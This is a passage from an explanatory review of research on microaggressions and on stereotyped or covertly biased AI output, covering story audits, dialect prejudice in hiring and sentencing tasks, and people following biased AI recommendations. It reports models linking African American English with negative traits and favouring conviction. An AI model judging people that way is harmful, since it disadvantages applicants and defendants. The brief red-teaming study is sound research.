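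He also cited a poll of 2,300 Americans by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the polling firm YouGov. It covered seven statements from Sue and colleagues' list. Telling a recent immigrant that they speak good English was inoffensive to 67% of Black and 77% of Latino respondents. "America is the land of opportunity" was inoffensive to about nine in ten of each group. Only "You are a credit to your race" offended most Black respondents (68%), and it offended half of Latino respondents. The poll presented the statements without the context that Williams says matters. Even so, the results make a fixed list of offending phrases hard to defend, and many automated checks for subtle bias closely resemble such lists.

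On prejudice, both sides cite the same 2017 study by Kanter and colleagues. The researchers asked 118 white students at a Kentucky college how likely they would be to think or say 30 things in imagined encounters with Black people. Students who rated themselves more likely to do so also scored higher on measures of racial prejudice, with correlations of about 0.4. This supports Williams, since people who say such things do seem to be more prejudiced on average. But for 16 of the 30 individual items, the correlation was below 0.2, so a single remark is often weak evidence that the speaker is prejudiced.

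Jussim and McNally make the most sweeping criticism in *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts*, a draft posted in 2026. They argue that nearly all the studies measure perceptions. Researchers ask people, for example, how often someone avoided eye contact with them because of their race, but don't check whether the other person did so, or why. Jussim and McNally compare this to asking candidates how many votes they think they won instead of counting the votes.

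Williams's side answers that psychologists measure many widely accepted things by asking people about them. Lilienfeld thinks this confuses a stimulus with a response. Sadness is a state of the person reporting it, so the report is good evidence, whereas a slight is partly an event in the outside world. He seems right. Emmer and colleagues note that 14 of 21 microaggression scales had excellent reliability, but this doesn't settle the matter, because reliability in that sense means that people answer the items consistently, and a consistent answer can still misdescribe an event.

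This matters less for studying felt harm, which depends mostly on perception, since a person who believes that a colleague despises them is hurt whether or not they are right. It matters far more to anyone deciding what speakers should stop saying. It also matters for estimating accumulated harm, because researchers can't add up slights without knowing how many there were. Jussim and McNally report that people taking one widely used questionnaire typically recalled each kind of event no more than three times in six months. Emmer and colleagues cite a study in which Black American adolescents reported more than five instances of racial discrimination a day, or about 900 in six months. The gap is narrower than these figures suggest because the questionnaire asks about many kinds of event separately, but it is still very wide.

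Jussim and McNally go too far when they describe the experiments in this field as studies of how onlookers judge invented scenes. The experiment by Walker and colleagues has weaknesses, but it exposed the women directly to the treatment and measured how they then performed.

### Following people over time

The most serious rival explanation for the link with mental health is negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious, angry or low whatever the circumstances. People high in it might notice more slights, dwell on them longer and report more depression, so reports of slights and depression would be correlated even if slights did no harm. In a second reply, *Psychology Cannot Afford to Ignore the Many Harms Caused by Microaggressions*, Williams answered with studies that followed the same people over time and linked everyday discrimination to later psychological and medical problems.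 Emmer and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which microaggressions predicted poor mental health even after the researchers allowed for neuroticism, a closely related trait.

The hardest test so far is *Daily general discrimination predicts changes in trait negative affectivity* (Daurio and Taylor, 2024), which used data from 4,244 American adults who answered the same questions up to three times, about ten years apart. The usual method for such data tests whether discrimination at one time predicts negative emotion later, after adjusting for negative emotion at the earlier time. But this method mixes lasting differences between people with changes within one person. Someone who is always gloomy and always reports slights can make it look as though one causes the other. Daurio and Taylor first estimated each person's usual level of both, then tested whether more discrimination than usual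 preceded more negative emotion than usual, and the reverse.

Daurio and Taylor had expected discrimination and negative emotion to influence each other, but they found influence in only one direction. People who reported unusually high discrimination at around 55 reported more negative emotion at around 64, though there was no such effect between 45 and 55. Negative emotion did not predict later reports of discrimination in either decade. This is evidence against Lilienfeld's alternative, but it is weaker than it may seem because a real effect can become undetectable over ten years, as Daurio and Taylor acknowledge. People who were generally gloomier also reported more discrimination throughout, and this kind of analysis sets that lasting link aside without explaining it. The sample was 91% white, and the questions covered disrespect for any reason, including age and weight.

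The longitudinal studies Williams relies on are similarly limited because they measure "everyday discrimination", which overlaps heavily with microaggressions but includes open hostility. They therefore don't show how much of the harm comes from subtle slights. The same applies to research on Black adolescents summarised by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. In that research, adolescents who experienced more racial discrimination than was usual for them had more depressive symptoms, both at the time and over two years later.

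A few recent studies measure subtle discrimination separately. *Overt and Subtle Discrimination and Psychological Well-Being* (Aral, Ceccon and colleagues, 2024) followed 323 American students from ethnic and racial minorities. Those who reported more subtle discrimination as they started college had more depressive symptoms four months later. The researchers report no such link for substance use or life satisfaction, and overt discrimination predicted none of the three outcomes. They registered their plan in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but they used a cross-lagged model, and the ordinary form of such models has the flaw just described. *The time-lagged impact of microaggressions at work* (2024) found that microaggressions predicted emotional exhaustion over three months among transgender and gender-diverse staff.

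Diary studies should be better still because they compare the same person on good and bad days, so a permanently gloomy temperament can't explain the result. But the recent ones are too small to settle much. *Racial identity profiles among Black adolescents* reports that the link between daily slights and anxiety or depression varied with how the adolescents thought about their racial identity, but cautions that some of the groups were extremely small. *Associations between microaggressions, depression, anxiety, and alcohol use among Black young adults* was a pilot study that calls its null results inconclusive, and some of its questions described overt acts.

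These findings contradict Jussim and McNally's claim that conclusions about impact rest "entirely on cross-sectional, correlational studies", and they make it unlikely that gloom explains the whole link. Frequent disrespect probably makes some people feel worse for months. There is some evidence, but not much, that subtle slights do so without any open hostility.

The claim that the harm accumulates remains almost untested. The closest test is in Paradies and colleagues. When researchers measured mental health within a year of the reported racism, the correlation between the two was −0.21, about the same as in one-off surveys. After more than a year it was −0.11, or about 1% of the variation. That looks more like recovery than lasting damage. But only a dozen studies contributed, and people's exposure to racism also changes over the years, which would weaken the correlation even without recovery.

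### When the slight comes from software

In *Algorithmic Microaggressions*, McClure and Wald (2022) define microaggressions by their role in society, as small slights that communicate a demeaning or excluding message about a marginalised group and so help to keep that group down. Nobody has to intend the slight, so on their account software can commit one, which it couldn't if a microaggression required a prejudiced mind. They compare software with a building that has no wheelchair access, or a company whose wall of past leaders shows only white faces. Visitors can reasonably conclude that they don't belong there, whatever the architect or decorator intended.

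McClure and Wald describe two forms of microaggression: stereotyping, which comes from training data full of stereotypes, and erasure, which comes from data in which a group barely appears. Their example of erasure is face recognition systems that failed on up to 34.7% of Black women and 0.8% of white men. Fixing one form can cause the other, which they argue happened when Google responded to complaints about offensive search suggestions. They hold the companies responsible and reject the defence that an algorithm merely reflects society.

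They argue persuasively that text can demean someone whatever the intent behind it. A reference letter that praises a woman only for her warmth demeans her whether a bigot, a busy manager or a language model wrote it. But their account of harm adopts the weakest claim in the research on people, which is that small harms accumulate. They say one bad result is easy to brush off, but a lifetime of them can do serious harm. Their definition also covers stereotyped suggestions that no member of the stereotyped group ever sees. These can't hurt the group's members directly, though they might harm the group by influencing the people who do see them.

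A chatbot's slight lacks several things that may make a human's slight hurt. Sue and colleagues' trap depends on a colleague or teacher who can deny the insult and hold a grudge. A user can tell a chatbot that it is being sexist at no social cost, and then close the window. There is no contempt behind the words and no relationship to spoil. Anger was among the outcomes that discrimination affected most in the experiments, and it may be weaker when there is no person to be angry at, though users can be angry at a company. This is reasoning and not measurement, and some of it could point the other way. People may take a machine's judgement as impartial and so find it more wounding. An employee who has to use the same assistant every day can't avoid it. And when a manager signs a letter that a model drafted, the recipient is again dealing with a human speaker and a relationship that can be spoiled.

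Jussim and McNally object that nobody recorded the slights, but a chatbot's words are easy to record. A researcher could randomly vary the chatbot replies people receive over several weeks, save every reply, and ask about mood each evening. This would be a far more direct test of whether harm accumulates than a questionnaire about remembered slights.

Someone would still need to judge which replies in the record were slights, and developers increasingly give that sort of task to language models. *Are Compliments Bad Now?* (Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 135 people with those of seven models available in August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Six other people were excluded because they had used AI to write their answers. The people and models rated ten short workplace dialogues from 1 (definitely not a gender microaggression) to 5 (definitely one).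 Eight dialogues came from accounts on a website where people post microaggressions they have experienced, and two were neutral.

People and models both rated the neutral dialogues as harmless. On the other eight, the models' average ratings ranged from 4.66 to 5.00 and the people's from 3.04 to 4.73. The most disputed dialogue, about restrictive gender roles, includes the line "I expect more from you". Men rated it 2.32 on average, women 3.07, non-binary participants 3.68 and the models 4.66. On several dialogues, people who had experienced similar treatment at work gave higher ratings than those who hadn't. The paper's title comes from a man's reaction to a dialogue in which a woman objects to being singled out as a "female mechanic".

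The explanations differed even more. People mentioned ambiguity or missing context in 7.87% of theirs, while the models did so in only one of 560, though newer models may hedge more. The models described a harmful impact in 47% of their explanations, compared with 6% of the people's. They may partly have been repeating the instructions, which defined microaggressions as having cumulative harm, but the people read the same definition. A "yes" was also more likely for the eight dialogues from the website, since someone had already chosen to post each one as a microaggression. Even so, people said outright that there was no microaggression in 13% of their explanations for those dialogues, and the models never did. A developer who used these models to count slights in a chatbot's output would get a higher count, with less doubt expressed, than a panel of people would give, and the gap would be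 widest for the subtlest text.

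## What stereotyped stories and search results do to readers

In 2023, researchers asked the chatbot Claude 2.0 for a very short story about an American star student who helps a struggling classmate in a foreign language class. In one of its stories, John excels at Spanish and tutors Maria, who recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her first language. Nobody in the story is unkind, and Maria does well in the end. One such story proves little, since some native speakers do struggle with written Spanish. The stereotype becomes visible only when someone counts who gets which role across thousands of stories.

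### Who struggles and who excels

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied 500,000 AI-generated stories in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They gave five leading models of the time 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, none of which mentioned race or gender, and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. Half of the prompts set up a hierarchy, such as a star student and a struggling one. The researchers then estimated the characters' race from their names. "Maria", for example, counted as 72.3% Latina, based on how people with that name describe themselves in Florida's voter records.

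The models wrote 75,000 stories in which a star student helps a struggling one. Maria was the struggling student in 13,580 of them (about 18%) and the star in 364 (0.5%). Sarah, a mostly white name, was the star in 10,925 and the struggling student in 5,939. Amari, a mostly Black name, was one of a few exceptions. Characters named Amari were almost always stars, but only one model, Google's PaLM 2, wrote those stories. Judging by names, 71% to 84% of characters in the stories without a hierarchy were white, depending on the model and the setting, compared with 59% of Americans.

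The imbalance is clear, but the most quoted figures overstate how large it would seem to a user. Shieh and colleagues write that people from minority groups are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to meet subordinate portrayals of themselves than empowering ones. In their October 2025 summary, Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once. If it had made him the star three times, the ratio would have fallen from 1,380 to 460. The share of stories is a more stable measure. Juan struggled in about 9% of Claude's two-student stories and almost never excelled.

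Those five models are long out of date, but newer ones show similar patterns. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected over 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model invented the rest. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, job, religion and other attributes.

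Le Jeune and colleagues looked for attributes that occurred together unusually often. They measured this with lift, the share of one group that has a trait divided by the share of all characters who have it. Non-binary characters working in the arts had a lift of 2.9, so if 10% of all characters worked in the arts, 29% of the non-binary ones would. The researchers kept pairs of attributes that had a lift of at least 2 and were unlikely to be due to chance. All 23 models gave non-binary characters arts jobs unusually often, and ten made rich characters Jewish unusually often.

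Few readers could notice a pattern like this. With those shares, ten stories about non-binary people would include about three artists instead of one, and most users ask for fewer than ten stories.

### What the raters judged

Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in Britain to decide which pairs were harmful. Each person rated 50 pairs, so each pair got about eight ratings. When the researchers pooled all ten languages, 118 of the 784 pairs counted as harmful, and every model produced at least 20 of them.

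Le Jeune and colleagues explain on the project's website that raters saw plain statements rather than stories, for example that low-income characters had a basic education more often than other characters did. The raters then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the association "reinforces a harmful stereotype". A rater can agree strongly without feeling hurt or thinking any differently about poor people afterwards. So the study measures what models write and what some members of the public think of it, but not how it affects readers.

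A pair counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. The researchers call this threshold conservative, but a pair can qualify even if only a bare majority agrees and the rest strongly disagree. The pair linking living in the countryside with being retired qualified with an average rating of 2.9, slightly below the neutral midpoint.

The panel was also about 90% white. Le Jeune and colleagues wanted a uniform panel because people from opposing cultures give conflicting ratings, but they acknowledge that British raters may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. Such omissions could matter a good deal, because about half of the harmful patterns appeared in only one or two of a model's ten languages.

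The 23 models rated the same pairs, and their average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.64. The models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, which fits the finding by Lagos Rojas and colleagues that models detect gender microaggressions more readily. But they rated stereotypes about income, education, age and religion as less harmful than people did. A developer who uses models to judge their own stories would therefore tend to miss stereotypes about class, which are among the most common.

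Fixing the stories isn't simple either. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, the number of harmful pairs tended to fall, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. A crude fix can also create a new problem. In an audit of 23,800 stories about talking animals, 41% of the characters were male, 57% had no clear gender and only 2% were female (University of Washington, 2026). Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, which would mean they have removed nearly all the female animals while keeping many of the male ones.

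A stereotype can harm people who never read the text containing it. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulated interviews with asylum seekers among the uses of model-written text. If officials practise on simulated applicants who are stereotyped, real applicants could suffer. Researchers would have to study the officials to find that harm.

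### From a story to a test score

Shieh and colleagues' audit included no readers, but they infer that the stories harm people, partly through stereotype threat. According to this theory, developed by the psychologist Claude Steele, people who know a negative stereotype about their group worry about confirming it, and the worry makes them perform worse. In a typical experiment, researchers remind some women of the stereotype that women are bad at maths, then give all the participants, who are all women, a difficult maths test and compare the two groups' scores.

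The link between this experiment and a chatbot's story is priming, in which a word or picture brings related ideas to mind, sometimes without the person noticing. Shieh and colleagues compare the words in the stories with word lists from priming experiments. One list, meant to evoke women, includes "dress", "lipstick" and "she". The stories also contain "she", but so does almost everything written about a woman, including the stories in which Sarah is the star. If the pronoun alone could lower women's scores, the woman's role in the story would hardly matter.

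*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes more of the underlying research. In one experiment, women who saw feminine words too briefly to notice them afterwards expressed a preference for the arts over maths. In another, from 1999, Asian American women did better on a maths test after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women.

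Later and larger studies have mostly given the theory less support. In 2014, two teams repeated the 1999 experiment after registering their plans. One found the pattern only when it left out participants who didn't know the stereotypes, and the other didn't find it. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) ran a registered experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14. They found no overall effect on the girls' maths scores, and no effect that depended on how anxious the girls were about maths or how much they identified with it. If about half the pupils were girls, the study would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

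The average effect across many studies is small but not zero. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) pooled results from 3,532 people under conditions that could occur in a real admissions or employment test, and estimated an effect of −0.14 SD. At that size, a random person who got the reminder would outscore a random person who didn't about 46 times in 100. The few studies that used real tests or rewarded good scores gave estimates between 0 and −0.14. The researchers found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

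Even these small estimates come from reminders given just before a test. A pupil who asks a chatbot for a story usually isn't about to take a test, and the reminder may be only a character's name. The audits therefore give little reason to expect lower test scores. They don't show whether a Latina pupil feels less at home in class after reading twenty stories about Maria, which is a separate question.

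Vassel and colleagues call for experiments on how such text affects people, and one would be easy to design. Researchers could give pupils the same tutoring stories for a term, assign the characters' names at random, then ask the pupils how well they think they fit in.

### Women, ovens and search errors

Wang and colleagues tested people's reactions in their image-search experiments. To find out which associations people regard as stereotypes, they first asked 80 people about 80 everyday objects. A majority considered only 13 of the objects, such as handbags and trucks, stereotypically male or female. Nobody considered keyboards stereotypically male or female, although earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards as a stereotype. Audits that rely on the researchers' own intuitions can make the same mistake.

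In the main experiment, 600 people each looked at a page of eight photos and imagined that it came from a search of their own phone. In one version the search word was "oven". Five of the photos contained an oven, and the other three were errors that showed women without one. Another version went against the stereotype by showing men in the three errors. The neutral version used the same photos of women but changed the search word to "bowl". The five correct photos contained both an oven and a bowl, so only the word and its associations differed. A parallel set of pages used hair dryers and toothbrushes.

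Participants described the page in a few sentences, then tagged and captioned new pictures. Many of them do this kind of work for pay, and Wang and colleagues wanted to see whether the stereotype would affect it. They then showed the page again and asked who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and what feelings women evoke. They also measured benevolent sexism, which treats women as precious and in need of protection. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found none of the differences they had predicted.

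With about 200 people per version, one such comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 SD, and the correction lowers that chance. An effect of 0.1 SD would usually have gone undetected. The exposure was also tiny. Anyone who grew up in the United States has seen women linked with kitchens thousands of times, so three more examples add little.

Search results may influence people more when they know less about the subject. Wang and colleagues cite research on obscure jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker), in which biased results changed beliefs. The evidence on occupations in general is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe the effects in earlier studies as very small, but *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content through Human Assessment* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which googling pictures of occupations strengthened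 gender bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences. The null result is good evidence only about the effect of a few errors that repeat a familiar stereotype.

The results for felt harm were clearer. A separate group of 50 women and 50 men rated how personally harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors. For men the difference was 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.59.

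Another 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about a wider range of errors. This time the difference was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Women reacted 0.25 points more strongly to errors that fitted a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a woman, than to errors that broke one. Men reacted 0.34 points more strongly to errors that broke a stereotype.

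These are modest differences on a ten-point scale, and the method made them easier to find. Each person rated several kinds of error, a design that can detect smaller differences than comparing separate groups. The researchers also pointed out the errors and asked directly about harm, which they liken to reading about a system's mistakes in the news. Someone who came across such an error while looking for a photo on their phone might only think that the software is bad. The experiments show that many women object to these errors when they think about them, but they don't measure how often the errors upset women in everyday use.

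### When a chatbot states the stereotype

A stereotype is more likely to change beliefs if a chatbot asserts it directly. Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo-typing*, had 990 people interact with a chatbot that endorsed the false claim that men outperform women at maths. Some participants saw the reply appear gradually, as if being typed, and others saw it without the animation. The animation made women more likely to believe the claim and more willing to share it.

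Everyone in the experiment was given the same claim, so the result measures the effect of the animation, not of the stereotype. The claim was explicit and only its presentation was subtle, so a filter that checks only the words would find no difference between the two versions. The researchers attribute the effect to the animated chatbot seeming more human. But how human the chatbot seemed was itself an outcome, so this explanation has the same weakness as the one for the office tasks in Walker and colleagues' experiment.

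People might also believe a stereotype more readily because a machine produced it, or less readily if they distrust machines. Serrano and colleagues looked for either effect by asking 122 Spanish speakers how much they agreed with statements about gender. Half of the statements, such as "Men suppress their feelings", came from Google's autocomplete, and the other half were well-established facts about gender.

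Telling participants that some statements came from AI made no detectable difference to how much they agreed with the biased ones. The median rating for biased statements was 3 out of 5 whether or not participants were told. Those who weren't told gave the factual statements a median of 4. This was a weak test of labeling because participants didn't know which statements came from AI. The sample was also nearly three-quarters male.

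### When an AI recommends a judgement

Advice about a particular person can have a stronger effect. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on first impressions with 782 people. In the first two, participants looked at photos of 12 men and 12 women and chose which two of six traits best fitted each face. Earlier raters had scored every trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women, so the researchers could measure how far each participant followed gender stereotypes before receiving any advice.

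Participants then judged 24 new faces, with two traits highlighted as an AI's recommendations, though the researchers had chosen them beforehand. One group got traits that fitted the stereotype, and their choices became more stereotyped. Another group got typically male traits for women and typically female traits for men, and their original bias disappeared and even reversed. But the recommendations that went against the stereotype had less influence than those that fitted it.

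In the other two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person based on traits that the researchers supplied. The descriptions also amplified or reversed the bias, depending on the traits. They made recommendations that went against the stereotype more persuasive than highlighted traits alone did.

"Bias" here means the choices people made while they could see the advice. A participant who always clicked the highlighted traits to save effort would look extremely sexist in one group and the opposite in the other, even if their views of men and women hadn't changed. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made both kinds of advice equally effective. But these results don't show that the influence lasted after the advice stopped.

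The three sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether stereotyped output changes people, but they measured very different kinds of change. Wang and colleagues tested whether three misplaced photos would alter opinions about women in general. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked about the claim the chatbot had just made. Allan and colleagues recorded a choice while an AI's suggestion for that choice was on the screen. The more directly the output answered the question, the more it seems to have influenced the answer. The studies also differ in their participants and materials, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

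If it is right, a story about Maria should have little immediate effect on what readers think of Latina students, because it doesn't ask them to decide anything. But someone reading the reference letter that praises the accountant only for her warmth has to judge her, and has a description of her to use, much like the participants who read GPT-3.5's descriptions. Those participants were judging strangers from a photo, however, and an employer would usually have more information.

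### Looking for stereotypes about oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied what happens when people test chatbots for a prejudice they have faced themselves. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*. Employers and even potential spouses may look down on people who attended them. The prejudice is easy to defend because it looks like a judgement of merit, although family money and location affect who gets into a prestigious university.

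The participants did red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to expose its faults. In sessions of two hours or more, they tried to get chatbots to express prejudice against people like themselves, using their own experiences of discrimination to work out what to ask. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others from the same treatment.

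The study had no comparison group, so some of the stress may have come from a long and unfamiliar task. The selection of participants could also have biased the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues chose people who had already had bad experiences with the stereotype, which may have made them more sensitive to it. But they also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and might have reacted worst. Turning them away was right, but it means the study can't show how bad the effects might be for the most vulnerable people.

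The participants' sense of agency probably came from their task, since they expected prejudice, looked for it and believed that finding it would help. A pupil who asks for a story about a star student, and finds that the struggling student is again called Maria, hasn't agreed to look for prejudice.

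## Covert bias in hiring and other judgements

People can miss out on a job because of a biased judgement they never see. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for such judgements in language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Instead of recordings, they gave the models 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and in its translation "be" becomes "am".

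The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared how probable various adjectives were as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

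Hofmann and colleagues call the hidden stereotypes more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people, going back to 1933. But the people in those experiments described a named group, while the models described the writer of a tweet, so the results aren't directly comparable. The ranking also shows only how strongly a model associates a word with one version of a tweet relative to the other. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after one version and 0.1% after the other, it would rank high, although the model would hardly ever produce it.

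The researchers then asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to match the writers with jobs. The models associated African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also reports imaginary trials in which the defendant's own words were the only evidence. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

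No court would use GPT-2 as a judge, and a model that convicts most people based on a tweet is unsuitable whatever dialect the tweet is in. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed these tasks. The results show that the association can affect a decision, but they don't measure how often it affects real decisions.

They also examined training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. GPT-3.5 had this training, unlike its predecessor, GPT-3. Between the two models, the average favourability of openly stated stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, while that of hidden stereotypes barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap therefore widened because the open stereotypes became more favourable.

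### Whether newer models still do it

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He gave them 15 short self-introductions, each in both dialects, and asked yes-or-no questions about the writers. All 19 models rated the writers as hireable less often when the introductions were in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. The gap was statistically significant for 14 of the models.

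Names had almost the opposite effect. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. He suspects that developers have trained their models against name discrimination because it is the easiest kind for auditors to check. An employer who tested only names could conclude that a system was fair, or even that it favoured minorities.

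The 30-point gap may be larger than anything an ordinary applicant would face. Törnberg wrote the texts from a list of dialect features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser use of such features strengthened the stereotypes. A yes-or-no question can also turn a slight difference into a complete reversal if one version falls just above the model's threshold and the other just below. The models may also mark down any informal writing in a job application. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and garbled text and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain their results, but Törnberg made no such comparison.

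Employers usually compare applicants, which may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models from 2024 rated tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The differences between dialects were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet alone, but grew when they rated both dialect versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the increase was about half on average.

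Two of the models showed more bias in the side-by-side ratings when they were told each tweet's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas these models were rating specific tweets. Both results are possible because a model can praise a group when asked about it directly and still rate its members' writing lower.

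Some of the apparent prejudice may be confusion. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probability of adjectives describing tenants, neighbours and roommates in ten publicly downloadable models. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by 0.18 SD. But varying something trivial instead of dialect, such as whether a person likes red or blue, also shifted the probabilities, and dialect had only a modestly larger effect. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which no coherent stereotype would explain. For African American English, the probability of the negative word in such pairs tended to rise more, so confusion probably isn't the whole explanation.

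The direction of racial bias can also depend on the wording of the job advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models in simulated recruitment favoured non-white candidates when the advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit.

The dialect gap therefore persisted at least into 2025 models, though its size depends heavily on the test. None of these studies covers flagship models from late 2026.

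Models can also express such bias in words. In *They are uncultured* (2024), a team at the University of Washington had eight models write conversations between colleagues about hiring, some about race and others about caste. Seven of the eight produced demeaning views in neutral-sounding language, and those about caste were more extreme. The study measured how often models produce such views, so it doesn't show whether reading the conversations would change anyone's hiring decision.

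### When a person makes the final choice

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from AI bias only if reviewers notice and correct it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested this with 528 people in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified. Names and student group memberships indicated race, and the researchers had selected CVs of similar quality.

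Each participant completed one round without AI and three with a simulated AI. The AI recommended one candidate of each race, showed a moderate racial bias, or recommended candidates of only one race. The researchers set the moderate level by having three real models rank CVs, using the method from *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025). That study was a simulation in which some systems discriminated especially against Black men. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

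| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white men | How often participants favoured white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% |
| White men only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white men | 26% | 25% |
| Non-white men only | 0% | 9% |

The 90% is easy to misread because "favouring white men" here means choosing both white men and one of the two qualified non-white men. The researchers left out rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice included three of the four qualified men. At the moderate level, participants chose one non-white man 75% of the time and both 25% of the time. Each qualified non-white candidate thus had a 62.5% chance of an interview, compared with about 75% when there was no AI. When the AI recommended only white men, his chance fell to about 55%, a serious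 loss for someone just as qualified as the men who replaced him.

Wilson says people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. Even when it was obvious, they mostly followed it. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor also followed them to some extent. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem.

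The four CVs in the experiment were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. The results don't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. But many real shortlists include close calls, and a consistent bias in them can still exclude a lot of people.

Participants also had little reason to be careful. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), they chose the unqualified candidate, whose CV was for a different occupation. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds and another 429 that had an error in the recommendations. A recruiter who has to work with the person they hire might read more closely, but one with hundreds of CVs to get through might rely on the AI even more.

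Participants in other experiments have followed the AI less closely. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people didn't always conform more to a model that predicted well. When they didn't, their decisions were less accurate but also less biased. Wilson and colleagues say the earlier evidence is inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

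### How a small bias can grow

People might also learn a bias from an AI and apply it to new cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed one such bias from people to a model and then to other people.

Glickman and Sharot began with 50 people, who saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. The network classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

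The network amplified the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. It answered "more sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt. If the faces don't help predict the label, the network is right most often if it always gives the more common answer.

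In the last step, 50 new people first judged groups of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then completed 300 rounds in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time over these rounds and 61.4% in the final block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

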